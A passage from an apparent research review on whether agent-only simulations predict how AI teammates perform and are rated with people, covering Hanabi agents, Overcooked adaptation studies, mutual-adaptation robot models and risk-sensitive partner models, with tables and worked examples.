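| Score with the person | 0.35 | 0.20 |
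| Self-play score | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Cross-play score, same design | | 0.23 |
| Cross-play score, other designs | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of moves | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Variety of moves and replies | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Instantaneous coordination | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Context independence | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.22 |
| Discarding a playable card | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Playing an unplayable card | 0.33 | 0.06 (not significant) |
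| Playing a playable card | 0.42 | 0.17 |

Self-play scores predicted ratings poorly partly because the scores barely differed between agents. Without the random agent, they ranged from 20.7 to 24.2, while people's ratings of the highest-scoring agents covered almost the whole scale. Each agent has only one self-play score, so that score can't explain why two people rate the same agent differently. A low correlation may therefore reflect disagreement among people as well as a poor ranking of agents, and eight agents are too few to separate the two.

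Siu and colleagues emphasise that an agent's average score with other programs predicted people's ratings of it better than the score people achieved with it, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Self-play scores predicted ratings better than human scores only when the random agent is included. Same-design cross-play scores did slightly better than human scores (0.23 against 0.20), but they cover only the five learning agents. The comparison is also uneven, because luck largely averages out over many games between programs but not over one person's three games.

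Instantaneous coordination had the strongest correlation in both columns. People gave the highest ratings to agents in the middle of the range, where a move gives some information about the partner's next move but doesn't largely determine it. Siu and colleagues suggest that agents at the high end rely on short-term signals that people can't follow. They expected a peak, so they fitted a curve to this measure, but a curve fits data from eight agents more easily than the straight lines used for the other measures. The best level would probably also differ in another game.

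Discarding a playable card had the steepest effect on ratings. Without the random agent, the fitted line drops by 9 rating points for each percentage point increase in such discards. But the other seven agents discarded playable cards on at most 0.5% of their turns, so an increase of a full percentage point is outside the range of the data.

Participants could press a button whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable, which gave more direct evidence that people notice bad moves. Of the presses after the agent played a card, 43% followed a card that was certain to fail given the agent's information. Of the presses after a discard, 13% followed a card that was certain to be playable given that information. Both mistakes were rare in games between programs, at about 1% of turns or less, except for the random agent's discards.

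### Why people preferred off-belief agents to Other-Play

Other-Play is the clearest case of a good agent-only score that did not carry over to people. It had the highest average with agents of other designs, 16.4 points. Any-Play, a method that trains for varied partners, scored 16.1, three agents trained by off-belief learning scored between 12.5 and 14.8, and SmartBot scored 10.4. But people rated Other-Play and Any-Play low, with Other-Play about level with SmartBot, and gave the off-belief agents some of the highest ratings.

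Other-Play matched SmartBot, a better result than it had in 2021, possibly because these participants were less experienced. Only 93 of the 241 people rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or more out of 7, whereas most of the 2021 participants were experienced. The novices in the 2021 experiment also rated the two agents about the same.

The choice of test partners probably helped Other-Play too. The agents of "other designs" included some trained with the self-play method that Other-Play builds on, or with variants of it. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that a different set of partners could have produced a stronger or weaker correlation with ratings. Agents trained on human play would have made the set more like the people it was meant to represent, but the researchers had none because the developers hadn't released them.

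Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) designed the method in *Off-Belief Learning* to stop agents from reading private meanings into hints. If two players have agreed to hint only at playable cards, telling a partner that a card is green also means "play this". An off-belief agent at the first level concludes only that the card is green.

It learns to do this by treating all past moves as if players had chosen them at random, since a random hint gives away nothing beyond its literal content. It also assumes that both players will play well from now on, so it still learns to give useful hints. The value it assigns to a position is

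$$V(h) = \sum_{g} P_{\text{random}}(g \mid h)\, S(g)$$

where $h$ is what the player has seen so far and $g$ is a full history of the game, including the cards that the player can't see. $P_{\text{random}}(g \mid h)$ is how likely that history is if everyone has been moving at random, and $S(g)$ is the expected score if everyone plays the new strategy from then on.

A second-level agent assumes that its partner has been playing like a first-level agent. If the partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent infers that the partner can see a reason against it. Further levels build on this in the same way. Each level has a single solution, so separately trained agents should arrive at the same strategy instead of inventing incompatible codes. The first level, which relies on literal hints alone, averaged 20.9 points in self-play.

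Hu and colleagues argue that people also reason only a few steps ahead about a stranger and can fall back on sharing information, which would make off-belief agents easier to understand. The agents also made sensible moves more often. The first-level agent played cards it knew would succeed on 13% of its turns, the highest rate of the eight, and the fourth-level agent almost never discarded a playable card.

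However, the off-belief agents also scored higher with people than Other-Play and Any-Play did. People may have liked them because they were easier to understand, because the team did better, or both. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since it compared existing agents that differed in many ways.

### Unfamiliar states in Overcooked

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that agents in Overcooked often fail with new partners because they end up in situations they never met in training, and that conventions are not the main problem.

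A guessing game illustrates this. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button has its own two bulbs, and pressing it lights the odd-numbered bulb for one animal and the even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob sees which bulb is lit and has to name the animal. He and Alice don't need to agree on a button, because whether the bulb's number is odd or even always tells him the answer. But if Bob trained with an Alice who always used the same button, he may guess wrong when a new Alice presses a different one.

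Gessler and colleagues tested the explanation in Overcooked by training ten agents in ordinary self-play and ten whose practice games began from a wider range of situations. They collected these situations by having the agents in the second group play one another and saving every tenth state. Each agent still trained only with itself, so the agents could not develop shared conventions. The wider practice reduced the gap between self-play and cross-play scores from 61 points to 8 in Forced Coordination, from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit, and from 118 to 71 in Coordination Ring. The other two kitchens had almost no gap to begin with.

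Unfamiliar states therefore explain nearly all of the gap in one kitchen and a large part of it in two others. In Coordination Ring, cross-play scores rose from 96 to 198, but more than half of the gap remained. The cooks in that kitchen need a real convention because they have to circle in the same direction.

If unfamiliar states are the main problem, a simulation can be a fair guide as long as its partners create the same situations that people do, which self-play agents may not. In Cramped Room, Gessler and colleagues' agents scored 259 with themselves and 257 with one another, which suggests that agents can easily work with unfamiliar partners in that kitchen. But when people played there with Carroll and colleagues' published agents and left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or repeatedly picked up and put down the same onion. The two studies used different agents,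 so the comparison is only suggestive.

Gessler and colleagues also built new kitchens where only one cook can see the recipe, so the cooks have to communicate. In one of these, agents with the wider practice scored 156 with themselves and −17 with one another (teams lose points for wrong dishes). Other-Play agents scored 122 and 4 in the same pairings. So conventions can matter in Overcooked too, but most earlier research used kitchens where they mattered less.

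### Preference and team score outside Hanabi

Hanabi is an extreme case because players can communicate only through their moves. A person paired with a partner that uses strange conventions will find it hard to understand and cannot ask what it meant. Siu and colleagues themselves warned in 2021 against generalising from Hanabi.

People can also prefer a lower-scoring agent in a game without hints. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) had 287 people catch moving targets alongside an AI partner. One agent planned the best route for itself and ignored which target the person was chasing. When targets were scarce, teams with this agent scored highest, but people chose it in 20% of comparisons with other agents. A version that avoided the targets the person was going for scored almost as well, and people chose it 65% of the time.

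The cause was different from the one in Hanabi. People disliked having targets taken from them, and they preferred agents whose individual scores were close to their own. Mayer and colleagues could predict 62% of people's choices of agent from scores and recorded behaviour, and more than 80% from questionnaire answers. The questionnaire had a built-in advantage, since people who have just called an agent fun and easy to play with will probably choose it.

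When one agent is clearly more effective, people may prefer it. *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) tested two Overcooked agents with 59 people. One agent trained in ordinary self-play, and the other trained under varying rewards for tasks such as delivering dishes. The second agent scored higher in four of the five kitchens, and people preferred it in those four.

In a second experiment with 116 people, McDonald and Gonzalez let participants choose which tasks their partner should favour. People enjoyed a partner they could control more than one with hidden settings, even after the researchers accounted for the score. Control raised enjoyment by 1.4 steps on a 21-step scale, about as much as one extra delivered dish, which raised it by 1.2. A test that records only points would miss the effect of control.

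This evidence doesn't show that agent-only scores predict team scores poorly, because the Hanabi correlations of 0.05 to 0.23 concern how people rated their partners. Siu and colleagues compared the scores themselves in 2025 and found that agents' scores with each other correlated with their scores with people, but only weakly once they excluded the random agent. Cross-play with other designs also ranked Other-Play and Any-Play above the off-belief agents, but people scored higher with the off-belief agents. In Hu and colleagues' earlier test, cross-play between agents of the same design had correctly ranked Other-Play above the self-play agent.

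## The case that people change the result by adapting

Most artificial partners play by a fixed rule. A human proxy may react to its teammate during a game, but it starts every game the same way. People learn the game as they play, and they may cover for a partner's weaknesses, go along with its plan, or resist it. A simulation can therefore underrate an agent that people would learn to use well, or overrate one that depends on its partner never changing.

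Tests still often use fixed partners, even when the agent is designed to adapt. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) presents an Overcooked agent that adjusts to its partner's skill and style, and tests it with a model that imitates human players but does not adjust in return. The agent also did well with people, scoring 22% to 47% higher than a rival agent, so results with a fixed partner aren't always misleading. Both the person and the AI adapt in only 7 of the 50 works covered by the review *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). Only the person adapts in 12, only the AI in 8, and neither in 23.

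### A model of adaptability

Robotics researchers have a simple model of how people give way. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) consider a person and a robot who start with different strategies for the same task. Their bounded-memory adaptation model assumes that the person reacts only to the robot's last few moves, and then either adopts the robot's strategy or keeps their own. If the person follows strategy $m_h$ and the robot follows a different one, $m_r$, the person's next strategy $m'$ has the probabilities

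$$P(m' \mid \alpha, m_h, m_r) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } m' = m_r \\ 1-\alpha & \text{if } m' = m_h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A person's adaptability, $\alpha$, is the probability that they switch to the partner's strategy after a disagreement.

People can't see a robot's strategy, so they have to infer it from its moves. Suppose a person's adaptability is 0.5 and they are 80% sure the robot is heading for the other goal. Their chance of switching is then 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. A robot is therefore more likely to persuade someone if its moves clearly show where it is going.

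In *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) describe a robot and a person carrying a table and trying to move it in opposite directions. The person's adaptability is unknown at first, so the robot starts with a range of possible values. Low values become more likely each time the person insists on their own direction, and high values become more likely each time the person switches to the robot's. The robot guides an adaptable person towards its own plan and follows a stubborn one. They call this mutual adaptation, as opposed to robot adaptation, in which the robot only follows the person's preference.

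An example over ten rounds shows how much adaptability can matter. The robot's strategy pays 10 points a round once the person joins it, disagreement pays 0, and the robot can instead follow the person's strategy for 6 points a round. The person starts in disagreement and switches with probability $\alpha$ after each round of it. A robot that always insists can expect a total of

$$10\sum_{t=1}^{10}\left[1-(1-\alpha)^{t-1}\right]$$

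because $(1-\alpha)^{t-1}$ is the chance that the person is still holding out in round $t$. The last column of the table is for a robot that insists for one round and then follows anyone who hasn't switched.

| Person's adaptability | Robot insists | Robot follows | Robot insists once, then follows if needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 60 | 72 |
| 0.1 | 35 | 60 | 58 |
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 54 |

Which robot is better depends on the person. Insisting helps only when the person's adaptability is above about 0.23. A developer who tests with a fixed partner unintentionally sets adaptability to 0, and will conclude that insisting doesn't help.

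Giving the artificial partner an average level of adaptability doesn't solve the problem. If half of all people have an adaptability of 0.5 and the other half never switch, the average is 0.25. With an artificial partner at 0.25, insisting earns 62 points and beats following. With the mixture of people, insisting earns only 40, because the gains with adaptable people don't make up for scoring zero with those who never switch. A robot that insists once earns 63 with the mixture, slightly more than one that always follows.

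Too much adaptation can also cause trouble. With a fixed partner, an agent that switches to its partner's plan after 90% of disagreements settles 90% of them in one step. But if the partner is a person who also switches 90% of the time, independently of the agent, the two usually swap plans and still disagree. They agree only if exactly one of them switches, which happens 18% of the time.

The model leaves out much of what people do. It holds adaptability constant during a task, and it doesn't allow the person to improve with practice or propose a third plan.

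### The robot arm experiment

Nikolaidis and colleagues found that their robot reached the better of two goals more often when the simulated user was more adaptable. But the simulated users followed the same switching rule that the robot assumed, so the simulation couldn't show whether real people follow it.

The researchers then tested the robot with 51 people, who used a joystick to direct a robot arm towards one of two bottles. Each participant first chose a bottle, and the researchers made the other one the better goal. One group's robot inferred both the person's goal and their adaptability. A second group's robot only followed the person's preference, and a third group's robot always went to the better bottle, whatever the person did. Everyone did the task three times.

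With the mutually adapting robot, 9 of 16 people ended the last trial at the better goal. With the robot that only followed, 2 of 17 people changed goal at any point. This is good evidence that the robot's behaviour caused most of the switching. Only one of the people who switched gave a reason unrelated to the robot, which supports this. Both groups had heard in advance that the robot had "a mind of its own", which may have made people more willing to give way but can't explain the difference between the groups.

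Twelve of the 16 people gave way and went to the better goal in at least one trial, but three of them later returned to their first choice. A single test round would not have shown this reversal.

The robot that ignored people always reached the better goal, since the joystick couldn't overrule it. But people trusted it significantly less than the mutually adapting robot, which scored 3.94 out of 5 for trust. They trusted the robot that only followed slightly more than the mutually adapting one, though that difference could be chance in groups this small. In a simulation that recorded only the goal reached, the robot that people trusted least would have looked best.

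### Learning the game and covering for a partner

People can get better at a game with any partner, or adjust to one particular partner. The vocabulary doesn't make this distinction clear, because researchers sometimes use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably, as Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) point out in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*.

Players in Liang and colleagues' study of GAMMA improved from round to round, probably mostly because they were learning the game rather than adapting to a partner. They met a different agent each time, and about half of them described themselves as Overcooked novices. Practised players might therefore rank the agents differently.

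Liang and colleagues also warn that people can hide an agent's weaknesses by doing the work themselves. If an agent never fetches dishes, a person may notice and fetch them all, while a fixed partner keeps waiting. The simulation would then exaggerate the difference between good and bad agents. That doesn't seem to have been the main effect in their own study, where they describe GAMMA's gains as larger with people than with a human proxy. Bad agents may have confused people too much for them to compensate.

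People can change how they play while the team's score stays about the same. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) had 23 people each play 20 games of Overcooked with the same self-play agent in a small kitchen called Cramped Room. Team scores did not change significantly from the first game to the last, but the people delivered a growing share of the dishes and the agent delivered fewer.

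In a separate group, 18 pairs of people improved steadily over their 20 games. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that people with the agent were learning too, but that it didn't show because the agent could do most of the work alone. This can't be the whole explanation, because two copies of the agent delivered about 7.5 dishes a game, far more than a person and the agent did together, so the mixed teams had plenty of room to improve. A person may also learn less from a partner that never adjusts in return. The study can't settle this, because the researchers recruited the two groups separately and intended the experiment as a demonstration of their software.

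The simulated score of 7.5 overestimated the score with people, both at the start and after 20 games. Practice doesn't necessarily bring people up to the level that an agent reaches with a copy of itself.

People may also adapt more reliably than the programs that stand in for them. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026) compared people with language models and computer-use agents in a game where players have to judge when to act. Across five types of partner, only the people consistently succeeded more often as the game went on. Greater caution could partly explain a rising success rate, so the researchers also measured how long players hesitated. If the result holds in other tasks, even a program that plays well at first will become less like a person with each round.

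### Training and testing with partners that adapt

If fixed partners are the problem, developers could use artificial partners that adapt. The obvious way is to train two adaptive agents together, but they tend to invent private conventions. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents this way in a version of Overcooked with three recipes. The cooks can't talk, each must supply one ingredient, and they succeed only if both work on the same recipe. The agents succeeded every time with the partner they had trained with, but only 19% of the time with partners from other training runs.

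NestRL avoids this by training agents in levels and freezing each level before the next begins. Level 0 consists of hand-designed cooks that ignore their partner. A level-1 agent trains with several of these cooks, so it has to work out which recipe its partner is making and join in. The final agent, at level 2, trains with several level-1 agents, so it learns how its moves affect a partner that is trying to adapt to it.

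Agents trained with earlier methods succeeded about 95% of the time with fixed partners, but only 35% to 56% of the time with unfamiliar level-1 partners. Biswas and colleagues then retrained each design with adaptive partners. The table shows success rates with unfamiliar adaptive partners before and after retraining.

| Agent design | Trained with fixed partners | Trained with adaptive partners |
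|---|---|---|
| LIAMx | 35% | 92% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| NestRL's own design | 63% | 82% |

LIAMx went from worst to best when trained with adaptive partners, so the choice of training partner mattered more than the design. However, the test favours training with adaptive partners (the second column), because the researchers made the test partners by the same procedure as those training partners.

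The agents' behaviour suggests why a fixed partner had been a poor guide. A fixed cook always starts on its recipe, so an agent can succeed by waiting to see which recipe that is. Level-1 agents learned to do this, and committed to a recipe after their fixed partner in 85.5% of games. When two agents that have learned to wait play together, neither starts. Agents trained with the earlier methods committed first in only 23% to 46% of games with level-1 partners, and often reached deadlock. The NestRL agent had learned to lead, and committed first in about 80% of games.

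Biswas and colleagues then had 25 people play two rounds of five games with NestRL and two with PACE, the strongest of the earlier methods. Teams with NestRL delivered a dish in 79.6% of games and teams with PACE in 52.0%. The two agents had scored similarly with adaptive programs, at 82% and 56%, whereas 95% was typical with fixed programs. Both the agents' ranking and their approximate scores with adaptive programs therefore held for people. This is only one comparison of two agents, and the close match could be partly luck.

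Delivery rates rose over the five games of a round with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE, and the difference in trends was significant. The researchers attribute the rise to the NestRL agent adapting to its partner. The people may have been adapting too, since an agent that commits early is easier to follow. Practice alone is a less likely explanation, because it should have helped the teams with PACE as well.

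NestRL's partners adapt by reasoning about what the other cook is doing, but Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that people may adapt in other ways. No training partner behaves like a person who gets annoyed and insists on a recipe, or who forgets what happened in the last game.

The agent in *CooT* uses a record of its last five games with a partner to choose moves that suit that partner, without retraining. In simulation, the researchers suddenly replaced one partner with another that had different habits, such as a preference for standing still. The agent recovered within six games, and in under four on average. This is a useful test of how fast an agent notices a change, but the new partner's behaviour doesn't depend on what the agent did. A person may change strategy because of the agent's last move, and change again when the agent responds.

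The 2026 conference version of *CooT* reports a human study that gave both sides time to adapt. Each of 36 people played eight games in a row with each of four agents in Coordination Ring, a ring-shaped kitchen. The researchers had also tested all four agents in that kitchen with ten unfamiliar programs. The clone in the table copies other trained agents, not people.

| Agent | Average score with programs | Average score with people | Rating for collaboration | People who chose it as best |
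|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 38.3 | 63.5 | 4.0 | 18 |
| MEP | 40.3 | 53.0 | 3.4 | 8 |
| Clone | 26.2 | 51.0 | 2.0 | 5 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 40.5 | 2.7 | 5 |

HSP scored highest with programs and lowest with people. The clone scored far below the others with programs, but about as well as MEP with people. The top three agents' scores with programs were too close for their exact order to mean much, but the clone's rise and HSP's fall are harder to dismiss. Still, CooT had the best average with programs across all five kitchens, so a developer who looked at the overall result would have picked the agent that did best with people.

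People may have been compensating for the clone, which would explain why it outscored HSP with them even though they gave it the lowest rating for collaboration. Or the clone may have happened to suit human habits better than those of the ten programs. Average scores over eight games can't show which explanation is right, or how much of CooT's lead came from the agent adapting and how much from people adapting.

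### When a misaligned partner helps

An AI partner is misaligned if its goals differ from the person's, or if its model of the person's goals or attitude to risk is wrong. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* that such a partner can leave people better off, but the result depends on their assumptions about how people respond.

In their model, an algorithm selects a few items from a longer list and a person picks one. Both have a true ranking of the items but work from a noisy version of it. In one of the versions studied, the probability of a noisy ranking $\rho$ is

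$$P(\rho) = \frac{e^{-\phi\, d(\rho, \rho^*)}}{Z}$$

where $\rho^*$ is the true ranking, $d$ counts the pairs of items that $\rho$ puts in the wrong order, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A higher $\phi$ means a more accurate person.

The paper's example is a map app that suggests two routes to a driver named Alice. She likes route 1 best, then 2, then 3. Choosing alone, she takes route 1 on 90% of trips and mistakes route 2 for the best on the other 10%. An app that ranked the routes as she does would show her routes 1 and 2, and she would make the same mistake just as often. An app that ranked route 3 above route 2 would show her routes 1 and 3. She never confuses those, so she would always take route 1.

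Song and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the algorithm's ranking swaps two of the items a person values least, the person benefits because the weaker alternative makes the good items easier to recognise. Moving the person's favourite item down always hurts them, since the algorithm will show it less often. The effect of changes between these extremes depends on how accurate the person is. People with very noisy judgments tend to lose from misalignment unless it affects only the items at the bottom.

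The person in this model chooses once, and their accuracy doesn't depend on the algorithm. They don't learn from earlier choices, wonder why an item is missing, or defer to what the algorithm seems to prefer. Song and colleagues list repeated exchanges and the effect of item order as future extensions.

Either kind of adaptation could undo the benefit in Alice's case. If she learns from experience to tell routes 1 and 2 apart, she takes route 1 every time without help, and the misaligned app adds nothing. Or suppose the app lists route 3 first and route 1 second. In the model, she ignores the order and still always takes route 1. If she instead accepts the top suggestion on one trip in five, she takes route 1 on only 80% of trips and route 3 on the rest, which is worse than choosing alone.

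The paper's simulation suggests that learning would matter for groups as well. Song and colleagues used about 5,000 people's rankings of sushi, added artificial noise, and had an algorithm offer each simulated person three of five kinds. Once the simulated people were accurate enough, further gains in their accuracy reduced the share who were better off with the algorithm. If practice makes real people more accurate, a tool that helps most of them in the first week may help fewer later.

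These results are theorems and simulations, so they show that a misaligned partner can help, but not that it does in practice. They still rule out the assumption that closer agreement with a person's preferences is always better.

### Helpful adaptation and giving way to a worse plan

When a person switches to an agent's plan, the team stops disagreeing whether or not the plan is good. In the ten-round example, suppose the robot is mistaken and its strategy really pays 4 points a round instead of 10, while the person's strategy still pays 6. The table gives the expected totals for the robot that insists once and then follows anyone who hasn't switched.

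| Person's adaptability | Robot's plan is better (10 a round) | Robot's plan is worse (4 a round) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72 | 45 |
| 0 | 54 | 54 |

The adaptable person scores 18 points more than the stubborn one when the robot is right and 9 points fewer when it is wrong. Researchers can't distinguish these cases just by counting how often people switch.

In the robot arm experiment, the two bottles stood in symmetrical positions, and the better one was whichever the participant hadn't chosen. People who switched were therefore following the robot rather than recognising a better plan for themselves. Switching improved the result because the researchers had arranged for the robot to be right. If they had given it the wrong goal, switching would have made the result worse.

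In the NestRL kitchen, cooks lose nothing by giving way, since a finished dish counts as a success whichever recipe they choose. An agent that takes the lead is useful there because the team only needs to agree. The good results with people don't show that an agent can safely lead when it can't tell which plan is better or when it misjudges how much risk the person wants to take.

Adapting to an agent can also do harm that appears only later. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* describes a risk that repeated exposure to AI advice erodes knowledge people have that the AI lacks. A person who gradually adopts the agent's habits becomes easier for it to work with and more like the artificial partners in the simulation. The simulated score may then match the real team's performance more closely, while the person becomes less able to catch the agent's mistakes.

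## When an AI partner misjudges a person's attitude to risk

An AI partner can share a person's goal and still plan badly for them if it is wrong about how much risk they will accept. A robot that expects its partner to take a dangerous short cut may set off along it alone. Mason Smith and Wenlong Zhang of Arizona State University tested misaligned partners of this kind with simulated people and then with real ones. They summarise the study in *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), a collection of workshop papers, and published it in full in a robotics journal as *What If I'm Wrong?*

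The results with programs and with people went in the same direction on every measure they shared. The strength of this evidence depends on how the researchers got real people to act risk-averse or risk-seeking.

### Cumulative prospect theory

Suppose that someone can choose between $100 for certain and an 80% chance of $130. The gamble pays $104 on average, but the Stanford AI Lab points out that people tend to take the certain $100 in cases like this.

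The noisily rational formula can't reproduce that tendency, because even with the most noise it predicts that half of people gamble.

Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, changes both ingredients of the average. It replaces each outcome $x$, counted as a gain or a loss from some starting point, with a subjective value:

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{a} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{a} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

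It also replaces each probability $p$ with a weight:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{c}}{\left(p^{c} + (1-p)^{c}\right)^{1/c}}$$

Tversky and Kahneman's estimates for a typical person were $a = 0.88$ and $\lambda = 2.25$, with $c = 0.61$ for gains and $0.69$ for losses. Because $a$ is below 1, a second $100 adds less value than the first. The value of $\lambda$ means that a loss counts 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size. The weights raise small chances of a gain and lower large ones, so 5% counts as about 13% and 80% as about 61%.

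With these numbers, the certain $100 has a value of $100^{0.88}$, or 57.5. The $130 has a value of 72.5, which falls to 44.0 when multiplied by the weight of 0.607. The model therefore predicts that the person takes the certain $100. The prize would have to rise to about $176 for the gamble to be equally attractive.

The distorted probability reverses the choice. If the person valued money in the same way but treated 80% as 80%, the gamble would be worth 58.0, still slightly more than the alternative.

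The model predicts that the same person will gamble when the amounts are losses. A certain loss of $100 has a value of −129.5, while an 80% chance of losing $130 has a value of −109.1, so the person prefers the gamble even though it loses more on average. "Risk-averse" and "risk-seeking" therefore describe how someone acts in a particular setting, and one set of parameters can produce both.

When a gamble has more than two outcomes, the theory ranks them and weights each by how much it adds to the running total. This is why the theory is called "cumulative". For a gain $x$ from a gamble $X$, the weight is

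$$\pi(x) = w\big(P(X \ge x)\big) - w\big(P(X > x)\big)$$

If a gamble pays $130 with a 50% chance, $100 with a 30% chance and otherwise nothing, the $130 gets a weight of 0.42 and the $100 gets 0.61 − 0.42, or 0.19. Losses are weighted the same way, starting from the worst. The value of the gamble, $\rho(X)$, is the sum of $\pi(x)\,v(x)$ over its outcomes.

### Risk in a two-player game

Psychologists call the ability to keep track of what others believe and want "theory of mind". Smith and Zhang call their version Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind, because the robot reasons about partners with different attitudes to risk. *Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination* (Ferreira, Santos and Gonçalves Melo Pequito, 2021) had already combined theory of mind with risk sensitivity in a theoretical model.

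In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how good action $a$ is in situation $s$. The action may lead to several next situations, each with a probability $p_i$. Each has a target value $\tau_i$, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of playing on from there. The expected form of the method moves the estimate towards the average target. Smith and Zhang move it towards the prospect-theory value of the targets instead:

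$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\Big[\rho\big(\{\tau_i, p_i\}\big) - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of each step.

In a hypothetical pursuit game, for example, a person and a robot choose routes at the same moment and catch a target only if they take the same route. On the short route, the team has a 90% chance of gaining 10 points and otherwise loses 10, for an average gain of 8. The long route always earns 7. If the two split up, they earn nothing.

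A player with the 1992 parameters values the short route at 2.5 and the long one at 5.5, so prefers the long one. If the estimate for the short route starts at 0 and $\eta$ is 0.1, one ordinary update raises it to 0.8, while the prospect-theory update raises it to only 0.25. A risk-seeking player who counts penalties at half their size, but otherwise judges routes by their averages, values the short route at 8.5 and the long one at 7, so prefers the short one.

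These are the team's average points if each person takes the route they prefer and the robot takes the one it expects them to prefer.

| Person | Robot expects a risk-averse partner | Robot expects a risk-seeking partner |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 7 | 0 |
| Risk-seeking | 0 | 8 |

The team does well with either kind of person as long as the robot has the right model of them. In a longer game, the pair could regroup after splitting up, so a wrong model might delay them instead of losing them the whole prize.

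A player's best move also depends on what the partner will do. Smith and Zhang handle this with level-k quantal response. Each player starts from a simple guess about the other's move, works out a noisily rational response to it, then a response to that response, and so on for a fixed number of steps.

The update applies the distortion again at every step, because each estimate feeds into the estimate for the step before. This doesn't happen in the one-off gambles of 1992. With the 1992 parameters and no discounting, a certain 100 points counts as 57.5 one step earlier and 35.4 two steps earlier. The parameters may therefore not describe how someone plans a long route, even if they describe how that person chooses between two lottery tickets.

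Smith and Zhang don't need records of human play because they train across a whole range of parameters. This is the same argument from coverage, applied to attitudes to risk instead of cooking styles.

### The study with programs and people

Smith and Zhang trained two robots in advance, one for a range of risk-averse partners and the other for a range of risk-seeking ones. They then paired each robot with both kinds of partner, so the robot's model of its partner was wrong in two of the four combinations.

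In the simulated trials, the researchers could set the partner's attitude to risk directly. They couldn't do this with people, so they varied what they told participants about the game. They described a high chance of a large penalty to make people act risk-averse, and a low chance of a small penalty to make them act risk-seeking. The analysis used 38 participants, who each played seven games of pursuit with a robot (266 games in all). The researchers excluded eight people who did not respond to the description as intended.

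The table shows what happened when the robot's model was wrong, compared with when it was right.

| Measure | Simulated partners | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Lower | Lower |
| Completed tasks | Fewer | Fewer |
| Length of game | Longer | Longer |
| How predictable the partner was | Less | Less |
| Risks taken by the team | More with risk-averse partners, fewer with risk-seeking ones | Same pattern |
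| How surprising the robot's actions were to the partner | More | Not measured directly |
| Trust in the robot | Inferred from other measures | Lower on average, and falling over time |

The simulated result is close to guaranteed, since a robot trained for one kind of partner will usually do worse with the opposite kind. The same result was not guaranteed with people, who might have ignored the description, or noticed what the robot was doing and gone along with it without losing reward, like the adaptable people in the robot arm experiment. The fall in reward with people is therefore evidence that a wrong model of a partner can do harm outside the simulation.

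The five shared measures aren't independent confirmations, though. A team that takes longer to catch its target will probably complete fewer tasks and earn less, so the first three rows may largely reflect one effect. The row on risks reflects the robots' behavior more than the people's. A robot that expects a risk-seeking partner takes more risks itself, which raises the team's risk total even if the person plays exactly as before.

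Trust can't be compared directly between simulated partners and people, because simulated partners can't fill in a questionnaire. Smith and Zhang instead used an existing theory of trust in automation to decide which game measures should matter. According to that theory, people judge a machine by how well it performs and whether its methods seem suitable. The simulation showed damage to both, and people then reported lower trust. The prediction was correct, but it depended on the theory as well as the simulation, because the game measures alone would have predicted nothing about trust.

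### Different beliefs instead of different preferences

Risk sensitivity is a preference, so two people can agree about the odds and still choose differently. Smith and Zhang gave their two groups different odds, which changes what people believe. Someone with no distortion could therefore behave as "risk-averse" after one description and "risk-seeking" after the other.

Suppose the short route in the route game earns 10 points before any penalty, and the long route still earns 7. One person is told that the short route carries a 50% chance of a 20-point penalty, so it averages 0 points. Another is told that it carries a 5% chance of a 2-point penalty, so it averages 9.9. If both simply maximise their average score, the first takes the long route and the second takes the short one, which matches the labels.

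The human results therefore test whether a robot does worse when it expects its partner to avoid risks and the partner takes them, or the other way round, not whether cumulative prospect theory describes people. This is useful because a robot has to coordinate with what people do, whatever their reasons. But the simulated partners took or avoided risks because of distorted values and weights, while the people may have done so because of what they had heard.

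Experience also changes people's beliefs about a risk, but not necessarily their preferences. Suppose someone is warned of a 50% chance of a penalty and treats the warning as if it were ten earlier attempts, five of which ended in a penalty. If they then take the risk 20 times and get four penalties, their estimate falls to 9 in 30, or 30%. Someone who dislikes penalties, however, may know the true odds from the start and still keep avoiding the risk.

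How much this matters depends on whether the game matched the descriptions. If it didn't, people could have found out over seven games, and the difference between the groups would have shrunk. If it did, the groups had different penalties as well as different beliefs, so comparing them mixes the effect of attitude with that of the game's difficulty. Comparing right and wrong robot models within one group avoids this second problem.

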